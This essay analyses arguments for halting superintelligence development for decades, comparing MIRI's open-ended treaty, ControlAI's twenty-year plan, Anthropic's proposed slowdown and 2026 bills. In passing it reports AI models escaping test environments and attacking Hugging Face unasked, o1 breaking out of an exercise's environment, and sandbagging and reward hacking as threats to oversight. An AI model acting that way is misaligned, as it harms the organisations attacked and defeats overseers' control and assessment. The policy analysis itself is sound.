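# Arguments that superintelligence should be halted for decades or longer

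## What would be halted, and what "decades" means

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, so far hypothetical, that substantially surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some of the people who expect such a system to kill or disempower humanity believe that a pause of months or a few years would not make it safe, and that work towards it must stop for decades, for generations or for good. The best known are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which asks for an international halt with no end date, and ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit whose plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years.

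Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, that nobody can yet align an AI system, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and the system's behaviour emerges from them. Nobody can adjust the weights afterwards to give the system a particular goal. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve: users can still craft inputs that draw forbidden answers out of a model, and models still "reward hack", or find unintended ways to score well on a task. This is decent evidence that present control over AI systems is incomplete, but it gives little idea of how long fixing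 this would take, and the case for a halt of decades depends on that.

### What stops and what keeps running

A halt would stop work that advances general AI towards superintelligence, but it could leave existing AI in use. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, existing chatbots and coding assistants would keep running, while states would forbid training new models above a certain size. States would also forbid research into better training methods, because these make a model more capable without making it larger. Narrow AI, meaning systems for a single kind of task such as reading medical scans, could also stay in use.

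The treaty would halt AI development well short of superintelligence. An AI that matched humans in every area could probably do AI research, and Scher and colleagues think it might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. They therefore want the halt to begin before anyone builds such an AI.

Other versions of the proposal would halt different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that governments should shut down all the large computer clusters on which companies train their most powerful models. He considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, and never on internet text, but would have dropped it if it complicated the deal. Since companies also use such clusters to run finished models for the public, his version would presumably have cut into existing services too. The ban proposed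 in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, is far more permissive and would let AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. But his definition of superintelligence includes the words "which no human can control", so a company could claim that its system is controllable and therefore exempt. This is a reason to define the banned systems by what they can do.

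A slowdown differs from all of these. Progress towards superintelligence continues, at a deliberately reduced pace.

### Six months, and "an extra year or two"

The first widely publicized request was for a short pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

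In TIME, Yudkowsky granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but argued that the open letter proposing it asked for too little to solve the problem. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he wrote that making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long", which means thirty years or more. This rough figure shows the order of magnitude he had in mind, but he drew it from an analogy with the history of AI development, not from separate estimates for each part of the alignment problem.

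The main request for a shorter delay now comes from inside the industry. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He said explicitly that this "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress.

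Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have done nothing useful with the time. He compared studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight. If current models are worth years of study, researchers would have plenty to work on during a halt that left those models running. But if a superintelligence would differ from current models as much as people differ from bacteria, neither two nor twenty years of study would be enough without some further insight.

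Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. As part of the slowdown, he suggested a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

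Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow AI development. In a model from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, a 60-to-90-day rule that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day rule by about two weeks. The distributions are wide, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, but the measure still falls well short of the year or two he had named. Lifland thinks that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small, and would begin with an immediate pause while the United States negotiates with China. He gives the MIRI treaty as one example of a deal worth seeking, though he does not forecast a halt of decades.

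Others reject slowing down altogether. Miotti writes that it would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 km/h to 50. After the 14-day offer, he corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), but still advised stopping the car. The analogy leaves out competing developers, who are much of the reason Amodei objects to stopping.

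### A prohibition without a date

The most widely signed call for a halt sets no time limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement contains little else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025.

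The signatories are a strange mixture. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking US military officer. A Future of Life Institute newsletter also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The highest signature count is 134,015, from the institute's list of open letters in mid-2026. The campaign's own page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the 134,015 figure is probably more recent.

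All those names show support for a conditional prohibition, but not for one lasting decades, because a person could sign believing that scientists will reach consensus by 2030. The signatories and their allies also disagree about what they have asked for. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, told the press that the text was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, as Castanet reported. Miotti cites the same text as a sign of momentum for an international ban. The British Labour peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, uses "pause", "moratorium" and a prohibition "for the foreseeable future" interchangeably. In September 2026 the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to halt "the most dangerous capabilities", especially recursive self-improvement, and to adopt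 licensing and liability for AI companies, in a *Statement* (2026) on that week's UN debates.

### Three kinds of halt and three claims about time

Hunt conflates three kinds of halt. A fixed-term halt has an end date. An open-ended halt has conditions that must be met before anyone lifts it; MIRI's treaty and the Superintelligence Statement are both of this kind. A permanent ban has neither an end date nor exit conditions. *A Narrow Path* calls for "at least" twenty years, which makes twenty years a minimum rather than a fixed term.

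If the United States, China and most other countries signed a treaty in 2027 to stop work towards superintelligence, researchers might find an alignment method by 2032 that nearly all of their colleagues accept, or they might still have no such method by 2047.

| Treaty of 2027 | 2032, with an accepted method | 2047, with no method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of twenty years | The halt runs for another fifteen years unless the parties amend it | The halt expires, safe or not, unless the parties renew it |
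| Open-ended, with exit conditions | The parties check the conditions and may lift the halt | The halt continues |
| Permanent ban | The ban continues | The ban continues |

The fixed term is too long in one future and too short in the other. Its advantage is that nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, whereas under an open-ended halt, companies with a great deal of money at stake will have every reason to insist in 2032 that its conditions have been met. Somebody also has to judge those conditions, and the Superintelligence Statement doesn't specify who. An open-ended halt might in practice be permanent. If the scientists agree in 2032 but the public still says no in 2047, the Statement's second condition keeps the prohibition in force.

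People's beliefs about how long the research will take are separate from the terms they would write into a treaty. Some claim that the research *will* take decades. They expect to have no method by 2047, so they should be very suspicious of one found in 2032, and their forecast was wrong if it holds up. Others claim more cautiously that the research *may* take decades, so governments should prepare for that. If a method found in 2032 works, they can welcome it and lift the halt, having paid for inspectors and institutions that were sturdier than necessary. If there is still no method in 2047, they will need those institutions. A third group claims that nobody should ever build superintelligence. For those who object to handing the world over even to well-behaved machines, neither outcome affects the case for a halt.

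Predicting that alignment research will take decades requires much more evidence than calling for preparation in case it does. The prediction requires some knowledge of how hard alignment is, and nobody has much. The call to prepare requires only a serious chance that research will not succeed quickly. Scher and colleagues make this more cautious claim, writing that their halt would last as long as necessary, "potentially decades". Yudkowsky's "could very reasonably take" in TIME is similarly cautious, although he is much more confident about what will happen if nobody waits. A critic who shows that alignment might take only five years therefore weakens the prediction but leaves the case for preparing mostly intact. However, the cautious claim cannot by itself justify a treaty that forbids superintelligence until 2047 whatever researchers discover. Anyone who wants a fixed minimum of twenty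 years needs either the prediction or a separate reason for setting a date.

### The argument in four lines

Those who want a halt of decades on grounds of safety argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody could undo a failure.
2. The science that would prevent one is immature.
3. Nobody can hurry that science, or at least not people as they are now.
4. So the halt must be long.

The first line of argument sets the standard of proof. If a mistake with superintelligence kills everyone, people can't use the ordinary engineering method of building something, watching it fail and fixing it. The second is that present knowledge falls short of that standard. Together they support waiting but don't establish for how long, and many people who want only a slowdown accept some version of both. Amodei does, at least to the extent of saying that safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities.

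The length of the halt depends on the third line, about which the camps disagree. Amodei expects a year or two of concentrated work on current models to achieve a great deal. Lifland does not believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the research, but he asks for a halt of many years without specifying decades. The words "or at least not people as they are now" allow for the possibility that people of enhanced intelligence might do the work faster, in which case the halt would have to last until such people exist. On the cautious reading, the third line becomes "it may prove impossible to hurry that science", and the conclusion becomes that the halt must be able to last for decades, even if it ends sooner.

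## The twenty-year moratorium in ControlAI's A Narrow Path

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The paper takes the risk of extinction from AI as given and asks what response would deal with it for at least twenty years and leave the world stable afterwards. It calls for countries to agree on that response, rather than have one country impose it on the rest. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, would add an international system to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would build a science of intelligence and then "transformative" AI that people control.

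Miotti explained the reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode from the same month. He expected superintelligence in three to fifteen years. The lower figure came from a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the upper one allowed for the possibility that training ever larger models stops producing gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. Miotti did not think the exact date mattered much, because an unsolved control problem would be as deadly in fifteen years as in three. But the range matters for the choice of twenty years, because if his forecast is right and nobody has built superintelligence by 2044, the laws are probably the reason. A ten-year target could be met by luck even if governments did nothing.

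### The four conditions of Phase 0

Phase 0 would prohibit using AIs to improve AIs, building AIs that can break out of their environment, and building "unbounded" AIs, whose abilities the developer can't predict. It would also cap general intelligence so that no AI system becomes superhuman across general tasks. The cap blocks the direct route to superintelligence, and the three prohibitions are meant to stop developers, or the AI systems themselves, from getting around the cap.

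Miotti considered the ban on AIs improving AIs essential because every other limit becomes worthless without it. If an AI system can redesign itself or its successor at machine speed, people can't follow the changes, and they have no reason to expect the successor to stay within the limits they set for the original. To avoid outlawing ordinary programming, the ban covers "found systems" that improve other found systems. ControlAI coined the term for AIs produced by mathematical optimization, such as ChatGPT, as opposed to code that a person wrote, such as a spreadsheet program. Miotti's example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. He would have let a company use AI to transcribe its engineers' meetings, and let chip designers use AI too. He left edge cases to the courts, such as an OpenAI engineer asking a chatbot for some code.

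When ControlAI posted a summary of *A Narrow Path* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that this condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems limited the condition to a very small part of AI activity. But nearly all useful AI systems today are found systems, as came up later in the discussion. People could still use ChatGPT under the condition, since it only forbids using found systems to build better ones. But AI companies increasingly do exactly that, as Amodei confirmed in his remarks on recursive self-improvement. The condition would now force them to give up a working method, so it would probably burden them more than it would have in 2024.

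The ban on AIs that can break out has a similar purpose. A restriction on an AI system is useless if the system can leave the environment where it applies. Miotti already had a small example in 2024. OpenAI had given its o1 model a hacking exercise that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It never left OpenAI's server, and people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out.

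Stronger evidence came in 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had compromised three organisations. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, so only the OpenAI case was clearly an escape. Under Miotti's rule, a developer who finds such an ability in a model must remove or contain it, and if that proves impossible, the model "shouldn't be around".

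Miotti used "unbounded" to describe an AI whose developer can't say before deployment what it will and won't be able to do. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers may still be discovering new abilities in a model a year after they finished testing it. Developers of narrow systems can easily say what their systems will do. AlphaFold only predicts protein structures, so nobody needs to worry that it will write malicious code. Miotti thought that developers of general systems could also meet this standard, at least if the systems fall well short of superintelligence. Under the plan, they would need to provide evidence only about dangerous or illegal abilities. A developer might show, for example, that a model had never seen any chemistry data and had no way to talk about chemistry.

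This condition could be much more restrictive than Miotti suggested. A chatbot's training data, drawn from most of the public internet, includes plenty of chemistry, and Miotti said that nobody can yet predict what such models will be able to do. Read strictly, the condition would keep new general models off the market until someone can make such predictions. A looser reading would require little beyond the tests that companies already run. Miotti also said that in twenty years without superintelligence, AI would still automate the vast majority of labour at current rates, which is hard to reconcile with the strict reading.

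The cap on general intelligence requires some way to measure general intelligence, and nobody has one. Miotti compared this to the time before people could measure temperature. Anyone can tell that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but nobody can say whether an AI system is at the level of a cat or a dog. Researchers have "scaling laws", formulas fitted to past models that relate computing power to overall performance, but these can't be used to predict at what point a model will program as well as a professional or become good at persuading people. The amount of computing used in training is the best available proxy, but it misses many improvements in capability. An improved training recipe, Chinchilla, brought large gains from the same amount of computing, and o1 improved its answers by computing for longer when a user asked it something. Miotti therefore wanted several kinds of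 limit at once, not just a threshold for computing power.

### After safety, a stable system and a science

These laws would do little good if only some countries adopted them. Miotti pointed out that even if one company learned to control its systems, a competitor or another country could still deploy a dangerous one. In his view, a breakthrough in alignment would not by itself make the institutions unnecessary.

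Phase 1 begins with non-proliferation because each additional country or company that has a dangerous system adds another chance of disaster and gives others less reason to hold back. Developers could no longer publish the weights of models above some level of capability for anyone to download. Miotti modelled the international structure on nuclear controls, with computing power in place of uranium. Powerful AI needs large, expensive data centres, and only a few companies can supply the machines for them, so inspectors have something physical to monitor.

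The interviewer raised the objection that a body with power over what everyone on Earth may build would be authoritarian. Miotti answered that people are already forbidden to build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and are glad of it. He added that waiting would make surveillance worse, because once dangerous AI has spread to every household, governments can only control it by watching them all. This is a good argument, but it will only persuade people who already accept the danger. It also assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing large data centres, which becomes less certain the longer the halt lasts.

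In Phase 2, once rogue projects are under control and the international system is stable, researchers would work on a "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) and on AI that is safe by design. With a mature science, a developer could predict how capable a model would be before training it. The result would be transformative AI, a tool for economic growth and scientific research, which Miotti distinguished from superintelligence. The plan's summary sets no point at which anyone should build superintelligence. Miotti came closest to naming a condition for ending the moratorium when he said humanity should not develop superintelligence "until we know how to control it".

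### Why twenty years

Miotti called the number "essentially a forcing function" when asked why the plan says twenty years and not five or fifty. He said policy proposals are often so vague that nobody can tell whether they would work, whereas authors who commit to a number have to check whether they expect their measures to prevent superintelligence for that long. He compared this to working on a mathematical proof, rather than having a general feeling that a measure will help on the margin.

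A fixed limit on computing power could prevent superintelligence for five years but fail within twenty. Suppose that governments cap training runs at a thousandth of the computing that superintelligence would require with present methods, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. (Both figures are invented.) After five years the requirement is 32 times smaller, and the cap still works. After ten years it is 1,024 times smaller, and a developer can build superintelligence without exceeding the cap. To prevent this for twenty years, governments would have to lower the cap over time or restrict research into better methods.

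However, any definite number would impose this discipline, whether fifteen years or fifty. Miotti also argued for a long period because governments are slow, agreement between countries is complicated, and people habitually underestimate how long their plans will take. He wanted a generous margin because missing the deadline could mean extinction. He thought people could finish in less than twenty years with a great effort, but also that those who know how long it takes to build institutions and new sciences tend to consider twenty years too short. The interviewer suggested that the number also gives people something to coalesce around, and Miotti agreed.

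The twenty years are best understood as a design target plus a rough allowance for delay, not as an estimate of how long alignment will take. Miotti didn't divide the problem into parts and estimate each of them. He thought twenty years might be enough to develop national safety policies, international institutions and the scientific foundations for safe *transformative* AI. Aligning a superintelligence is harder and could take much longer.

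A target of this kind supports only the cautious claim that governments should prepare for a long halt. The plan says "at least" twenty years, but Miotti's reasons support building barriers that *could* last that long. He did not object when the interviewer said that in principle the halt should last as long as it takes to solve the problems.

### Would the measures last that long?

Critics can run Miotti's test themselves. In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises research hackathons on AI safety, held one to find faults in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* includes the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T. Giftson reviewed each of the plan's six policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about capabilities, too little incentive for states to sign the treaty, an inequitable licensing scheme and no preparation for rare, extreme events.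 Giftson's proposed remedies include oversight of AI chips from manufacture onwards, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Even with these measures, Giftson wrote, nobody could guarantee twenty years without superintelligence.

This was one participant's entry in a short event, and the summary lists these faults without demonstrating them. The reviewer picked out two that seem serious: the lack of incentives for states, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging threatens this plan in particular because the rules on escape and on unbounded AI depend on developers knowing what their systems can do.

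A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, because governments can monitor large data centres, but this doesn't easily stop people from finding better methods. This is probably the hardest objection to answer over twenty years, as the invented cap above suggests. The ban on AIs improving AIs would remove the fastest source of better methods. But Miotti said that ControlAI wanted to leave many normal activities alone, "like humans improving AIs", and a few thousand talented people might find many better methods in two decades. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid such research, which makes it more intrusive but also more likely to pass Miotti's own test.

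One commenter doubted that AI developers and the companies that rent them computers would be quick to use an emergency shutdown, since it would cost them money, and proposed giving the switch to the regulator. The same person then noticed that the plan might already provide for this through hardware controls. Another reader checked the introduction and judged about half of its factual claims accurate. For example, A Narrow Path cites a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test to show that AI can rival humanity. The reader thought that claim was probably true anyway, and considered the piece no worse than others in the AI policy debate. The poor footnotes are a reason to check ControlAI's factual claims, but they have little bearing on whether the four conditions would work.

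### The bills of 2026

ControlAI has since focused on persuading legislators. It calls its current strategy the Direct Institutional Plan and says the plan applies the principles in *A Narrow Path*, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of *Designing the DIP*. Miotti returned to the Future of Life Institute podcast to argue for a global ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. The twenty-year figure doesn't seem to appear in these demands or in the bills that ControlAI has helped write or shape.

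The first of them reached the British Parliament on 8 September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the relevant human authorities. According to Mondaq, the government would also have to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources or inputs that could contribute to building such a system. The bill would also require the United Kingdom to seek an international prohibition.

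This definition closes the loophole in Miotti's "which no human can control". A perfectly aligned superintelligence would presumably still be illegal, because it would be *capable* of neutralising the authorities even though it would never do so. The provisions that Mondaq describes include neither an end date nor exit conditions, so on this wording the ban would stay in force until Parliament amended or repealed it, even if alignment research succeeded.

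Parliament is unlikely to pass Sobel's bill. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. A week after its introduction, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but that the government had said a ban was not the right approach. In October the government was still struggling to agree on how far any AI rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of getting much further.

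In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act at about the same time, with advice from ControlAI. Their press statement, which the conservative website RedState quotes in *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules. Only the pause has an exit condition, and a regulator could satisfy it in a year or two by publishing rules, whether or not anyone had learned to align an advanced AI system by then.

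When Sanders announced the bill, his office expected to introduce it within weeks. Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* described the bill as unlikely to become law. Sanders is an independent and Casar is a Democrat, and the Republican majority in Congress has little reason to support a bill that conflicts with the White House's AI agenda.

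ControlAI has also shown a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti says that it would leave other AI development alone, so it seems to include nothing like Sanders's pause. He hopes to win over Republicans as well, and cites Vice President JD Vance's advice to AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". A narrow ban should be easier to pass than a broad one, but if companies may keep making general AI more capable, somebody has to tell them where to stop. That requires measuring intelligence, which *A Narrow Path* leaves to Phase 2. Until then, the four conditions were supposed to keep developers well short of superintelligence. A bill that drops them to win votes would have to rely on regulators to recognise a precursor to superintelligence.

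A later Parliament or Congress can also repeal a national ban that has no end date. Miotti accepts that a national law can't stop another country from building superintelligence, and he wants bilateral agreements as a first step towards a worldwide prohibition. Whether that prohibition lasted twenty years would depend far more on how many governments still wanted it after five or ten years than on the term set in any statute.

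## MIRI's halt with no end date

Unlike ControlAI, which chose a number of years to test its plan against, MIRI does not specify in its proposals how many years a halt should last. It wants the halt to continue until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and its researchers have said it could last anywhere from years to centuries.

MIRI does not oppose superintelligence in principle. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. MIRI (2024) described this history in its *Mission and Strategy Update* and quoted Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, who said that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By then MIRI thought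 it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough, and it made policy and public communication its priorities.

This failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. But MIRI was a small organisation, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mostly on building a community, and it believes that most other researchers have worked on irrelevant questions. If it is right about them, few people have seriously tried to solve the problem, and the record is a poor guide to how long a large, well-funded effort would take.

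### From "indefinite" to "centuries"

In TIME, Yudkowsky gave no conditions for ending his "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, but he did not mean it to last forever. He wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that this would require "precision and preparation and new scientific insights". He also wrote that he would have backed a six-month moratorium if there had been a plan for survival that needed only six months. By the same reasoning, he would presumably reject a twenty-year moratorium if nobody had a plan for using that time.

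In its 2024 update, MIRI called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and added two conditions for ending the halt. Humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, must have "drastically changed", and developers must be able to keep such systems away from malicious or careless people. In a footnote, MIRI called the prospect of never building superintelligence "an enormous tragedy".

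A few months later, MIRI (2024) summed up its objective in its *Communications Strategy* as "Shut it Down". Only a footnote explained that MIRI wanted humanity to build these systems eventually, "but only once we know how to do so safely". A politician who reads the slogan without the footnote could easily think MIRI supports a permanent ban. MIRI chose blunt wording because it feared that the usual political process would reduce a more diplomatic request to an ineffective compromise. It also made a smaller request for an "off-switch", meaning the monitoring, controls and procedures that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development if they ever decided to.

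Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a halt should last as long as people need, "be that years, decades, or centuries". They would lift it once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and thought this would probably take years or decades of focused effort. They argued that researchers know of many unsolved technical problems and have probably overlooked many more, and that the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving them with confidence.

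Barnett and Scher would start with a short pause, which the United States might begin alone because most of the leading AI companies are there. Governments would use the pause to deal with immediate dangers and set up a long moratorium, which would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues later roughly estimated that the United States might gain only about six months by halting alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that the two countries together might gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. A partial halt could therefore provide roughly the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

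Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", so their prediction, unlike the title, would no longer apply if that understanding improved enough. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In its preamble, the parties affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", but Article XV makes the treaty "of unlimited duration". The international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the same clause.

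MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the Barnett and Scher report doesn't estimate how long the halt would last. MIRI still wants a long-term moratorium "until the field is advanced enough to build powerful systems safely", and would begin with the off-switch if governments won't yet agree to halt. These conditions are much the same as in 2024, although AI systems have become far more capable. That is consistent, because the length of MIRI's halt depends on how well people understand AI, and MIRI considers that understanding still in its infancy.

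### Preparing for a long wait

Scher and colleagues defend the length most fully when they answer their own question, "Why do we need to halt for so long?" They say that alignment is probably a difficult technical problem and that it is hard to be confident about any solution. A long pause would let people work carefully instead of rushing. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but say it might not be enough. Because experts disagree about how hard the problem is, they argue, governments should prepare for a long pause in case researchers need it. The agreement lets leaders end the halt early if they later decide that a shorter one is enough.

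To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose that researchers need between 1 and 100 years, and are as likely to need 1 to 10 years as 10 to 100. A log-uniform distribution fits this description and is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude. The chance that a halt of *t* years is long enough is then log₁₀(*t*)/2, which is about 35% for 5 years, 65% for 20 years and 85% for 50 years. A five-year halt would therefore help a great deal, but would probably still be too short.

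On these numbers, a halt that can end early would probably be much shorter than a fixed term of 50 years. If governments built institutions that could sustain a halt for 50 years, but lifted it as soon as researchers had a method that works, the halt would last about 18 years on average and would have a 50% chance of ending within 10.

However, the same spread creates a political problem, because the longer the halt has gone on without a method, the longer people should expect it to continue. At the start, the halt has an even chance of ending within 10 years. If researchers still have no method after 5 years, it has an even chance of ending by about year 22, and if they have none after 20 years, by about year 45. A government that had told voters to expect 10 years would have to ask them in year 5 for about 17 more, and in year 20 for about 25 more.

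All of these results depend on the assumed spread:

| Time that alignment research needs | 5-year halt suffices | 20-year halt suffices | 50-year halt suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years, log-uniform | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| 1 to 20 years, log-uniform | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 1,000 years, log-uniform | 0% | 15% | 35% |
| 1 to 100 years, each year equally likely | 4% | 19% | 49% |

Someone who is sure that alignment will take at most 20 years doesn't need a treaty that can last for 50. A five-year halt should seem too short to find a complete solution to anyone who thinks alignment will take at least 10 years. People who agree that it will take between 1 and 100 years can still disagree about whether a 20-year halt would probably be enough, depending on whether they treat each year or each doubling of the time as equally likely.

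The dispute is therefore about the spread, which nobody can estimate from past data because nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence. Amodei evidently puts much more weight on the first year or two than MIRI does. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. By the commenter's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century had also looked stuck, because they assumed absolute rest existed and spent decades searching for the ether, until Einstein dropped the assumption. This is a good reason not to rule out a quick solution, but the physicists still lost those decades, so the example supports a wide spread better than a short one.

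Someone who defended MIRI's stance in the same discussion was comfortable relying on the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time", and would have been "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without it. This premise supports a halt but doesn't show that it must be long, because "in time" means before somebody builds superintelligence. If alignment takes eight years and superintelligence arrives in five, a halt of three or four years would give researchers enough time.

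MIRI's own staff don't share a single estimate either. According to the update, they had different levels of hope for technical research, and Yudkowsky and Soares believed that humanity shouldn't even attempt alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. This position is much stronger than the one Scher and colleagues defend, and a wide spread of possibilities is not enough to support it.

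The table also leaves out the downsides of waiting, so a longer halt never looks worse in it. With the original spread, extending a halt from 5 years to 6 raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, while extending it from 50 years to 51 adds less than half a point. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths, but do not do so themselves.

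MIRI also argues that even if alignment turned out to be easy, governments would still have to deal with the concentration of power, the misuse of AI by people, mass unemployment and other problems of unknown difficulty, and would probably want "at least years" for this. Each extra problem lengthens the halt. If the time needed for one of them had the same log-uniform distribution as the time needed for alignment, and was independent of it, the chance that 20 years would be enough would fall from 65% for alignment alone to 42% for both.

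This is a weaker reason for a long halt than alignment is. Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive such problems, even if they led to unprecedented catastrophes. Governments could therefore make some mistakes and correct them, which they couldn't do after losing control of a superintelligence. It is also hard to see how a government could fully prepare for mass unemployment while the treaty forbids anyone to build the AI that would cause it. Finally, "at least years" could mean much less than decades.

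### "Need" and "might need"

One critic of the agreement accepted that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it does need to, and complained that the paper blurred the two claims. The complaint is partly fair. In their answer about the halt's length, Scher and colleagues claim only that it might need to last decades. But they introduce that part of the paper by listing "halting for decades" among the components they consider "necessary to a successful plan". They go on to defend the *ability* to halt for decades, which is what they should have listed.

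The critic insisted on the difference for a practical reason. If researchers might solve alignment in a few years, it matters how fast they can work during the halt, and a ban on AI research would slow them down. Besides time, they benefit from money, talented colleagues, plenty of computing power and more capable AI systems to experiment on. The invented numbers are based on a fixed research time, but the halt could change it. If the research took twice as long under the ban, a 20-year halt would be enough in 50% of cases instead of 65%, and a 5-year halt in 20% instead of 35%.

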